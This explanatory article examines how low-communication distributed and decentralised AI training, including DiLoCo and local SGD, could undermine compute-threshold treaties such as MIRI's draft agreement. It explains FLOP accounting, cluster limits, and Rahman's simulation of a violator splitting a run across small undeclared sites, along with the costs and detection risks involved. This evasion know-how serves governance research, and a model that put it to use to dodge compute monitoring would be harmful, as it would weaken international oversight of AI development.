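# Low-communication and decentralised AI training as a threat to compute-threshold treaties

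## What a compute treaty counts, and why large training runs needed one site

A compute-threshold treaty is a proposed international agreement that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. "Compute" means both that computation and the chips that supply it. Governments would check the cap by registering the specialised chips used for training and monitoring what those chips do. No such treaty is in force, and there is no sign in public reporting up to late November 2026 that any governments are negotiating one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the draft's fifteen articles with commentary.

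Proposals of this kind depend on companies training the largest models with thousands of chips gathered in one or a few places, because buildings that hold so many chips are hard to hide. Companies gather the chips this way because of how training works.

### Measuring a training run

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it a batch of text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software compares these predictions with the real text and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This list of corrections, one number per parameter, is called the gradient. The software uses it to make a small update to the parameters, then moves on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters,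 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this took about 235,000 updates.

Almost all the work in an update consists of multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. One such arithmetic operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a run measures its training compute. The standard estimate of that total is

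C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to the gradient costs about twice as much, which adds four. INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

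Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP using the active parameters. Anyone applying a legal limit who used all 72 trillion instead would get a figure eighteen times too high.

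Regulators would rather limit a model's capabilities than the compute used to train it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits compute because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can calculate the training compute, C, before starting, and it tracks both cost and capability reasonably well. But better algorithms and data produce a stronger model from the same FLOP, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A fixed limit therefore admits more capable models over time. The relation between compute and capability is also less well understood for training that follows the main run and for the computation a finished model uses to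 answer.

### Why developers put the chips together

Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses as a benchmark for large runs. NVIDIA's H100, a common reference chip in this field, performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 1,200 years to do that training. Developers therefore have to divide the work among thousands of chips, and how they divide it determines how much the chips must communicate.

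The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process a different share of the batch, so each group's gradient reflects only the text in its share. The groups then exchange and average their gradients, and all apply the same update, so the copies are identical again before the next batch. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But every copy must send and receive a message about as large as the model itself for every batch in the run.

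For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, that message, the gradient, comes to about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per parameter. Epoch AI calculated that over a household connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the full training run about 5,000 years. A business line of 10 gigabits per second is faster, but in one second it can carry the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. Links inside modern data centres run at 400 gigabits per second or more, and developers could get that speed most easily by putting the chips in one building.

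A single site also had smaller advantages. Rahman notes that one staff can maintain all the hardware, and that breakdowns do less harm when chips can share memory, so the developer can back up the half-trained model less often.

The result was a small number of very large facilities. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. Epoch AI's article on AI's power problem puts xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 350 megawatts, with plans for 1.5 gigawatts, in the range of the world's biggest aluminium smelters. Satellites can photograph these facilities, and grid operators can see how much power they draw. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s.

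Even so, using a single site was convenient rather than necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Google trained Gemini 1 and 1.5 across several data centres, while Meta used one or two for its Llama 2 and 3 models. Companies that train across several sites connect them with dedicated optical fibre and still exchange updates after every batch. Epoch AI studied an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each link between neighbouring sites would have to carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI judged the plan feasible but expected companies to prefer one big campus as long as they could get enough electricity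 there.

Splitting a run in this way does little harm to a treaty. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, so inspectors would find it and count it like any other. The treaty is at risk when the sites are small enough to escape registration and an ordinary internet connection can link them.

### Run thresholds in law, and the missing treaty

A run threshold is a limit on the total FLOP used to train one model. Several laws already contain one. Under each of them, a developer that exceeds the threshold takes on duties but may still train the model.

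| Instrument | Run threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer evaluates the model for safety and tests it with simulated attacks |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer publishes safety information and reports incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports the run and its security practices to the government |
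| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the class of models with "systemic risk". Laws like these apply to companies that operate openly and can be fined. A treaty between rival states is harder to make work, because each side will suspect the other of running a secret project and will want proof that it is not.

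Diplomacy has so far not dealt with limits on AI training. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to US export controls. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, told the newspaper in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance.

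The mood changed somewhat during 2026, as more powerful models appeared and AI agents broke into outside computer systems. After a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive governance, and one former US official thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion piece from the same weeks, attributed this to competition, because no company or country will slow down alone. In November, after President Trump and President Xi met in China, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with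 AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. None of these accounts mentions a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

### How the MIRI draft is meant to work

The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections and adjust the limits. MIRI does not expect states to sign it without preliminary steps, and its *Summary* of the text sketches a gradual approach in which the two countries first track their own chips and exchange limited information, then give notice of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify.

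The draft divides training runs into three bands by compute. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate in advance, and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved in writing. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training but allows for specific exceptions, such as medical technology. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

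MIRI's drafters deliberately chose a cautious threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and they admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The threshold is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the drafters assumed that algorithms would improve for a year or two before any agreement took effect. They estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. This is far below a leading laboratory's budget, so the treaty would have to restrain many more actors than the few companies at the frontier.

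Inspectors cannot see a FLOP total from outside a building, but they can find and count chips. The draft therefore adds a cluster threshold, solely to make the run threshold enforceable. Anyone operating chips together must declare them if they exceed 16 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of hardware with the combined speed of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared site, a facility whose chips are registered and open to monitoring. The country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Separate monitoring would cover new chips from the factory to a declared site, which is practical because few companies can make them. Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network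 traffic, and rerunning work that operators had declared. The draft also restricts research that would undermine these controls, including research on training across many sites.

Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents where they are, without monitoring, provided they do not link them into larger clusters or use them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues argue that few private individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect hobbyists, and that a lower limit would be harder to police. They rate data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes in its note on the thresholds that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

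### Sixteen chips and five years

If small clusters go unwatched, a treaty needs some other reason to think they are harmless. The draft's answer is that they are too slow. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of about 15,840 trillion operations per second, the figure in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of peak is a reasonable working assumption:

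15,840 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A five-year training run would end with badly outdated methods. The same cluster could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so the rules on approval and monitoring depend much more on honesty than the outright ban does.

Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the violator. H100s work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the draft counts the operations in whichever way gives the higher total. With 8-bit training at 50 percent of peak, they estimate that 10^24 FLOP would take two years and 10^22 about a week. MIRI comments that a two-year training run would still be unprecedentedly long, and that someone might notice it.

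Both estimates are for one cluster working alone. If sixty such clusters could train a single model together without losing efficiency, the five years would shrink to one month, and none of the sixty sites would have enough chips to require registration. Real networks lose efficiency, in some arrangements a great deal, but the run could take many times longer than a month and still finish years sooner than on one cluster. The draft forbids combining clusters this way, since it defines a cluster to include chips that work together over a network. But as MIRI's 2026 article notes, a ban is not necessarily enforceable, and the owner of one small cluster could deny taking part in a larger run.

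The drafters knew of this risk but thought ordinary internet connections would be too slow for anyone to exploit it. That was a safe assumption when the copies of a model had to exchange gradients after every batch. It became less safe with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, in which each copy trains on many batches before the copies exchange anything.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and the models that people can train below the threshold must be safe enough to ignore. Joint training across small sites threatens the first condition, and progress in algorithms weakens the second. The two problems also make each other worse. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, so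 does the number of chips that a network of hidden sites needs to train it. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents was meant to spare inspectors from monitoring small clusters, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that they will have to do so if developers can pool those clusters.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers on this subject often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. Engineers once called any training on more than one chip distributed, but that now describes every large model. Kryś and colleagues proposed a clearer distinction based on who is in charge. Distributed training takes place across distant sites under one coordinating party, as when OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses sites that many parties contribute, with little or no central control. Their example is INTELLECT-1,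 although they add that no project was yet fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. Epoch AI's titles use "decentralized" for both kinds, including the 23-site plan, which is clearly distributed under these definitions.

Large companies and decentralised startups use the same training techniques for different reasons. Large companies spread their runs across several sites because they cannot find enough electricity in one place. The startups want models that no single company owns. Kryś and colleagues estimated that investors had put about $145 million into these startups by mid-2025.

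Distributed and decentralised training present different problems for a treaty. A government or company that secretly broke a compute limit would be doing distributed training. One organisation would buy the chips, pay the staff and know every address, so an investigator who identified it could uncover the whole network. A decentralised run may have no central organisation. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which the machines assign one another work and verify it, carry on when some of them fail, and accept replacements without anyone's permission. The authorities would have no obvious party to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. But such a network would be hard to keep secret, because it has to attract contributors. Rahman's study of evasion concerns distributed training, since it assumes a well-funded developer with many small sites. Much of the practical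 evidence that models can be trained over ordinary internet connections, however, comes from the startups' decentralised runs.

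## Four views of what distributed training does to compute treaties

Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. That December, Clark (2024) observed in *Import AI 393* that the company was challenging an assumption behind much of AI policy, that compute is centralised. Most later writers on compute limits agree that this assumption matters, but they disagree about how far distributed training undermines it and what governments should do.

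One view is that compute thresholds will fail whatever governments do. Another is that the danger is small as long as few organisations own most of the chips. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, thinks better definitions and ordinary enforcement can narrow the loophole. Peter Barnett, also a researcher at MIRI, thinks governments should act early because several trends are weakening their control at the same time. Some of these arguments concern domestic laws, and not all of those apply to a treaty.

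### Thresholds will fail because training is ordinary computing

Distributed training is only one part of the case against compute thresholds. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, begins with a problem that affects any fixed threshold. Compute gets cheaper every year, so the threshold gradually covers startups and other small developers, and governments have to raise it to avoid burdening them. But better algorithms soon let small models match what only large ones could do before, and raising the threshold lets even more capable models fall below it. GPT-4, which the essay describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters, came out in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

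Developers can also move compute to a stage that the threshold does not cover. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, seemed to perform better when they had more time to reason about a question, which uses compute after training instead of during it. Just after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the next generation of large models, Hyperdimensional wrote that the o1 models would probably have fallen outside it.

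Distributed training also gives developers a way to evade thresholds deliberately. The essay gives the example of "know your customer" rules, under which data centre owners would have to check the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a large model. Checking every customer would be too burdensome, so the rules need a threshold, and evaders can use it to work out how much they can safely rent. A developer could split a run among three or four data centres, or perhaps many more, and stay below the limit at each.

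Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, a term that recalls splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP training run for the language model BLOOM could, in theory, have passed for 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

Hyperdimensional considered the methods very likely to improve because almost everyone in AI research would gain from them. Large companies cannot get enough electricity at one site. Most universities have a few hundred AI chips at best and would like to pool them, as would startups. American export controls force Chinese developers to make the most of limited hardware. The essay did not predict how much the methods would improve.

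In 2024 nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip, and according to the essay itself, its scenario might never be possible. Some of these doubts have since weakened. INTELLECT-1 combined chips from contributors in several countries, and Rahman cites experiments in which developers mixed chip types without making the model worse.

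The essay concludes that governments do not control AI by default and will do harm by pretending otherwise. It compares strict limits on development to the war on drugs, which drove the drug trade out of sight. It accepts thresholds only as a temporary way to identify the few largest companies, and recommends that governments build institutions that can keep order while AI spreads.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, made a more general argument in a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy*. According to Ansari, Mueller holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing". A state that wanted to govern it as a general capability would need total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Ansari also says that if distributed training keeps scaling up,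 governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

Training a large model currently takes specialised chips that only a few factories make, so Mueller's conclusion is weaker than it would be if any computer would do. The MIRI draft would register those chips and leave other computers alone. Hyperdimensional's example is also easier to evade than the draft would be, because its customer checks cover one data centre at a time, whereas the draft would track new chips from the factory. This tracking would be less effective for the many chips that companies have already sold, which is where the sceptics' case against a treaty is strongest.

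### The threat is limited while few organisations own the chips

Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the more relaxed view, drawing on interviews with three researchers. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained that data is delayed at every connection it passes through, and longer routes have more connections. Data is also delayed because light travels through optical fibre at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and larger models require more data to be sent. Erdil considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) on a network of ordinary computers. Training across several small data centres might work, but less efficiently than at one site.

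If a frontier run needs proper data centres, governments have few organisations to watch. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for one, even counting all their sites. A government could track the chips these companies buy, wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use, and sharing those records could expose a customer who split a run among several providers.

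The article also considers a developer who builds in secret. Data centres for such a run would still be too large to hide. If the developer made each one small enough to go unnoticed, connecting them would take huge amounts of optical fibre, and people would see the construction work. Future models will probably need about ten times as much compute, which would make concealment even harder.

The claim about fibre is the weakest part of this argument. Sites need such cables only if they exchange updates after every batch, and the article itself mentions DiLoCo, which avoids that. By spring 2026 a group had trained Covenant-72B, a much larger model than INTELLECT-1, over the internet. According to Rahman, that run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eightieth of the compute behind Llama 3.1-405B. Erdil's doubt about frontier models may still be right, but a network can now train a fairly large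 model without new cables.

Transformer's headline ends in "yet" because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. This type of training requires less communication between chips than learning from a fixed body of text. If it becomes a larger part of development, companies could spread their training more widely, and governments might no longer have large buildings and cable projects to observe. Erdil stressed how little researchers understood about this.

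Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, although he was more optimistic about the technology. After reviewing methods for reducing communication, he judged that training over the internet was probably feasible even at the frontier, but he doubted that decentralised projects could collect enough chips to do it this decade. Companies with enough chips can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to use the public internet.

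Sevilla also conceded that if regulators rely on training taking place in large data centres, decentralised projects limit the scale of the models that regulation can affect. Anyone could train a model up to the size that such projects can reach without using a site that regulators monitor.

Kryś and colleagues argued in July 2025 that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. Large companies can adopt any technique that helps small groups, and they start with far more hardware. They can also better afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect both compute and policies such as export controls to stay important for the foreseeable future.

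The same paper warns that low-communication methods make compute structuring much more feasible. It finds that work on customer checks and on monitoring chip use is moving too slowly to address this. It also suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

All these writers compare small sites with the frontier, which makes sense for the EU and California laws because their thresholds are meant for the largest developers. But a treaty like MIRI's sets a fixed limit far below the frontier. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models, yet the top of their range, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was already more than half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training. The frontier would also stop moving away if a treaty stopped lawful developers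 from advancing. *The Closing Window* points out that even if most chips remained easy to track, the untracked remainder could still be large enough for a prohibited run.

### Better definitions and ordinary enforcement can narrow the loophole

In May 2026, Rahman tested the MIRI draft against a determined, well-funded developer trying to violate it, under conditions chosen to make this difficult. In the scenario, each of the developer's sites stays within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the sites communicate over connections of 100 megabits per second. The authorities are actively searching, using satellites, power and water records, traffic monitoring and inspections of suspicious buildings.

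Satellites and power records would be little help, because a site below the limit does not use enough power or give off enough heat to stand out. Investigators would need to watch network traffic or visit the site.

A successful treaty would also give violators more time. Today a very long training run is wasteful, because a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

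T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where T is the length of the run in years, and the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. (The rates are continuous, so a doubling each year counts as 0.69.) Each dollar currently buys 1.37 times as much chip performance every year, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest models grows 3.5-fold:

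T = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or about four and a half months

Under the treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware efficiency, 50 percent in software efficiency and 3 percent in spending:

T = 1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

The treaty would slow everyone else down, so a violator could train for two years without the result becoming obsolete. The assumed growth rates come from correspondence with the MIRI draft's authors, and nobody can check them in advance. But Rahman's conclusion does not depend on two years of training, because the simulated networks exceed the thresholds by wide margins even after six months of training.

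Rahman finds that such networks could exceed every compute threshold that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, at hardware costs from $1.6 million for the MIRI limit to $3.8 billion for California's. The case for enforcement is that building such a network can expose the violator to detection. Spreading a run over many sites wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips and more people to install and maintain them, any of whom could talk to the authorities. Large purchases leave financial records, and an inspection of one site may produce evidence about the others.

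Rahman therefore recommends mostly familiar remedies, including a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, financial investigations and challenge inspections, which are on-site visits at short notice. Rahman also wants the cluster threshold to limit memory as well as computing speed, but rejects limits on internet speed as unenforceable and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

This argument works best against a large private operation. States are the parties a treaty most needs to restrain, but against them Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as low in effectiveness and the other recommended measures as medium. The argument is also weaker for small violations, because the cheapest simulated network that exceeds 10^24 FLOP has only two sites, which a few people could run. Rahman concludes that the combined measures would let AI governance continue "without loopholes",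 but these ratings support only a narrower claim, that a violator would find larger runs increasingly difficult to keep secret.

### Governments should act before they lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to halt or slow AI development if they later decide to. He does not assume they should do so now, and he treats distributed training as one obstacle among others.

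He argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The parameters of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte and are easy to copy, and developers save many copies during training. A government that trained a dangerous model and later agreed to delete it could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. He concludes that governments have to prevent the training itself, and that a treaty that stopped most violations could still fail because of one hidden training run.

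Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take this option away from governments, including distributed training, chip smuggling, better algorithms, AI systems that automate AI research, and states that refuse inspections. Several of them, such as better algorithms and distributed training, make one another worse. Untracked chips add hardware to a hidden network, and distributed training makes international verification harder to agree on because inspectors have more places to check.

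Governments could respond to better distributed training, but the responses become more intrusive. Barnett suggests that the memory limit Rahman proposes might be enough. If not, governments could lower the number of chips anyone may operate without monitoring, which would bring many more owners under inspection. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although skilled violators might escape detection. Alternatively, they could give the task to intelligence agencies.

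Nobody knows at what point these responses would stop working, because researchers cannot say how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Governments might recognise the limit only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends acting now on measures he considers relatively cheap. He wants governments to locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip manufacturing in few places. He also wants the United States and China to begin exchanging information about their data centres.

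Ansari's timetable supports the case for starting early. Chips able to record and prove how much training they have done would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036, depending partly on how quickly distributed training matures. These dates are one researcher's estimates, but even the later one leaves little time for delay.

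Barnett's reasoning also has a gap. An invisible limit would justify acting early at any time, so governments cannot use it to decide how early is early enough. The recommendation therefore depends on the measures imposing little burden even if they are never needed. Locating chips largely meets that condition. Discouraging small buyers from owning them would burden universities and startups more, and Hyperdimensional names both among the groups with most to gain from pooling their hardware. Barnett also accepts that monitoring on this scale is less useful to a government that would be satisfied with legal liability and company safety reports.

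### Where the positions meet and where they part

Rahman and Barnett should not count as independent sources, because both work at the institute that wrote the draft treaty, both use that draft as their model, and Barnett relies on Rahman for the memory limit. Their positions are compatible, since a government could close the loophole in the definition while taking early steps to track chips, though Rahman is more confident than Barnett that ordinary enforcement would restore control.

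The technical agreement extends beyond MIRI. Sevilla and Rahman agree that distributed training can work at large scale, and Rahman credits Sevilla's reviews with inspiring the simulator behind the 2026 study. Kryś and colleagues expect compute to remain important, but they also accept the sceptics' point that splitting a training run has become easier. None of the four positions depends on small, distant sites being as efficient as one data centre.

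Some people would welcome the loss of control. Long (2024), in *Position Paper*, written from the perspective of someone who builds decentralised systems, accepts that they get around centralised governance but argues that they reduce the risk from frontier AI. Kryś and colleagues also list possible benefits, among them less concentration of power. Better evidence about hidden networks would not settle that dispute, which is about who ought to control AI. It could settle much of the disagreement among the four positions, which comes down to these questions:

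1. How much quality does a model lose when many small sites train it? Rahman and Sevilla expect a loss that a developer could make up with more compute. Transformer infers a substantial loss from the fact that companies still prefer giant campuses. Rahman's estimates for hundreds of sites extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

2. How much compute could someone gather without declaring it? Heim and Pilz point to the small number of companies with enough chips for a frontier run, and Sevilla doubts that volunteers and startups could collect that many. Barnett is more worried about smuggled chips and about governments that build up hidden stocks before a treaty takes effect. A treaty with a low limit needs a much better answer than one aimed only at the frontier.

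3. Would anyone find the network? Heim and Pilz trust purchase records and cloud companies' data. Rahman expects staff, money and inspections to give away a large private operation, with less confidence about a state. Hyperdimensional fears that strict rules would push developers further out of sight.

4. Can governments adapt the treaty's text at a cost they will tolerate? Rahman thinks a memory limit would burden few legitimate users. Barnett expects later changes to be more intrusive if that one is not enough. Mueller's objection implies that the changes would never end, because each new limit would have to reach further into ordinary computing.

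## How sites can train one model while rarely exchanging updates

Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over household connections counts only the time spent exchanging gradients. It multiplies the run's 235,000 updates by the time one exchange takes:

2 × 671 × 10^9 parameters × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

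The factor of 2 accounts for each site having to send its own gradient and receive the combined one. Epoch AI rounds the result down to 5,000.

A faster connection, a smaller model or fewer bits per number would shorten each exchange. Low-communication training starts by making the exchanges less frequent. The sites still make all 235,000 updates, but they work separately and combine their results only once every H updates.

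### Local SGD

The simplest way to turn a gradient into an update is to subtract a small multiple of it from the parameters, a rule called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. ("Stochastic" means random: a batch is a random sample of the data, so its gradient is only an estimate.) In local SGD, K copies of the model apply this rule separately to different data. On every H-th step they replace their parameters with the average of all the copies:

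x_k ← x_k − ηg_k, on most steps

x_k ← the average of (x_k − ηg_k) over all K copies, on every H-th step

Here x_k stands for the parameters of copy k, g_k for the gradient of its latest batch, and η for the step size.

If H is 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H is larger, the result differs, because the copies have different parameters after the first step and each then calculates its next gradient from a different starting point. The copies drift further apart the longer they train without exchanging updates, and averaging several good models does not necessarily produce a good model.

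Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved a limit on this drift for problems in which the error is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The squared distance between the copies and their average grows at most with the square of H. If H stays within the order of √(T/K), where T is the number of steps and K is the number of copies, the drift hardly matters in a long run, and the K copies make progress K times as fast as one.

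Stich cites a stricter limit, of the order of T^(1/4) ÷ K^(3/4), for less regular problems such as language models, whose error is not shaped like a bowl. Neither formula gives an actual number of steps, because both leave out constants. If every constant were one, a run of 64,000 steps on eight copies could go about 90 steps between exchanges under the first formula and about three under the second. Theory gave no reason to expect that a language model could go hundreds of steps between exchanges.

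### DiLoCo: inner steps and an outer step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reported successfully training small language models with 500 steps between exchanges. Most earlier experiments had exchanged parameters at least every 20 steps, and in 2021 Ortiz and colleagues had concluded from tests on image recognition that local SGD had trouble at large scale.

DiLoCo is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each replica takes many inner steps alone, and then an outer step merges the replicas. One round works like this:

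1. All k replicas start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data and ends with its own parameters, θ_i. For these steps it uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which adjusts the step size for each parameter according to that parameter's recent gradients.
3. Each replica calculates its pseudo-gradient, the total change in its parameters since the last exchange: Δ_i = θ − θ_i.
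4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) ÷ k.
5. The outer step changes the shared parameters using Nesterov momentum: v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). Every replica copies the new θ, and the next round begins.

In the outer step, v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients that gives less weight to older ones. Douillard and colleagues set μ to 0.9 and η to 0.7.

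Only the fourth step uses the connection between sites. A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, so each exchange takes as long as before, but the sites make H times fewer exchanges. The running averages that AdamW keeps for each parameter stay at the site. Douillard and colleagues tried sharing these averages too, which tripled the traffic without improving the model significantly.

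With μ at 0 and η at 1, the outer step would just average the replicas, as local SGD does. The average moves much less than the individual replicas because replicas trained on different data change in largely unrelated directions, and these changes partly cancel out. In the DiLoCo experiments, the length of the average change shrank with the square root of the number of replicas, so with eight replicas it would be about a third as long as one replica's change. Momentum makes up for this in directions that persist from round to round. If Δ stayed the same every round, v would build up to 10Δ and each outer step would approach 7Δ. Changes that reverse from one round to the next mostly cancel out in v.

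Why the method works so well is less certain than its arithmetic. Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum by experiment, after tuning several outer optimisers, and only hypothesised that it suits pseudo-gradients that span hundreds of steps. Plain SGD performed poorly. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also performed poorly and was unstable.

### What the first experiments found

The models in the 2023 experiments had 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. The main test started with a 150-million-parameter model that had trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, then trained it for another 64,000. The table compares four ways of continuing the training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and lower is better.

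| Method | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight replicas, data parallelism | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas, DiLoCo with H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many updates | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

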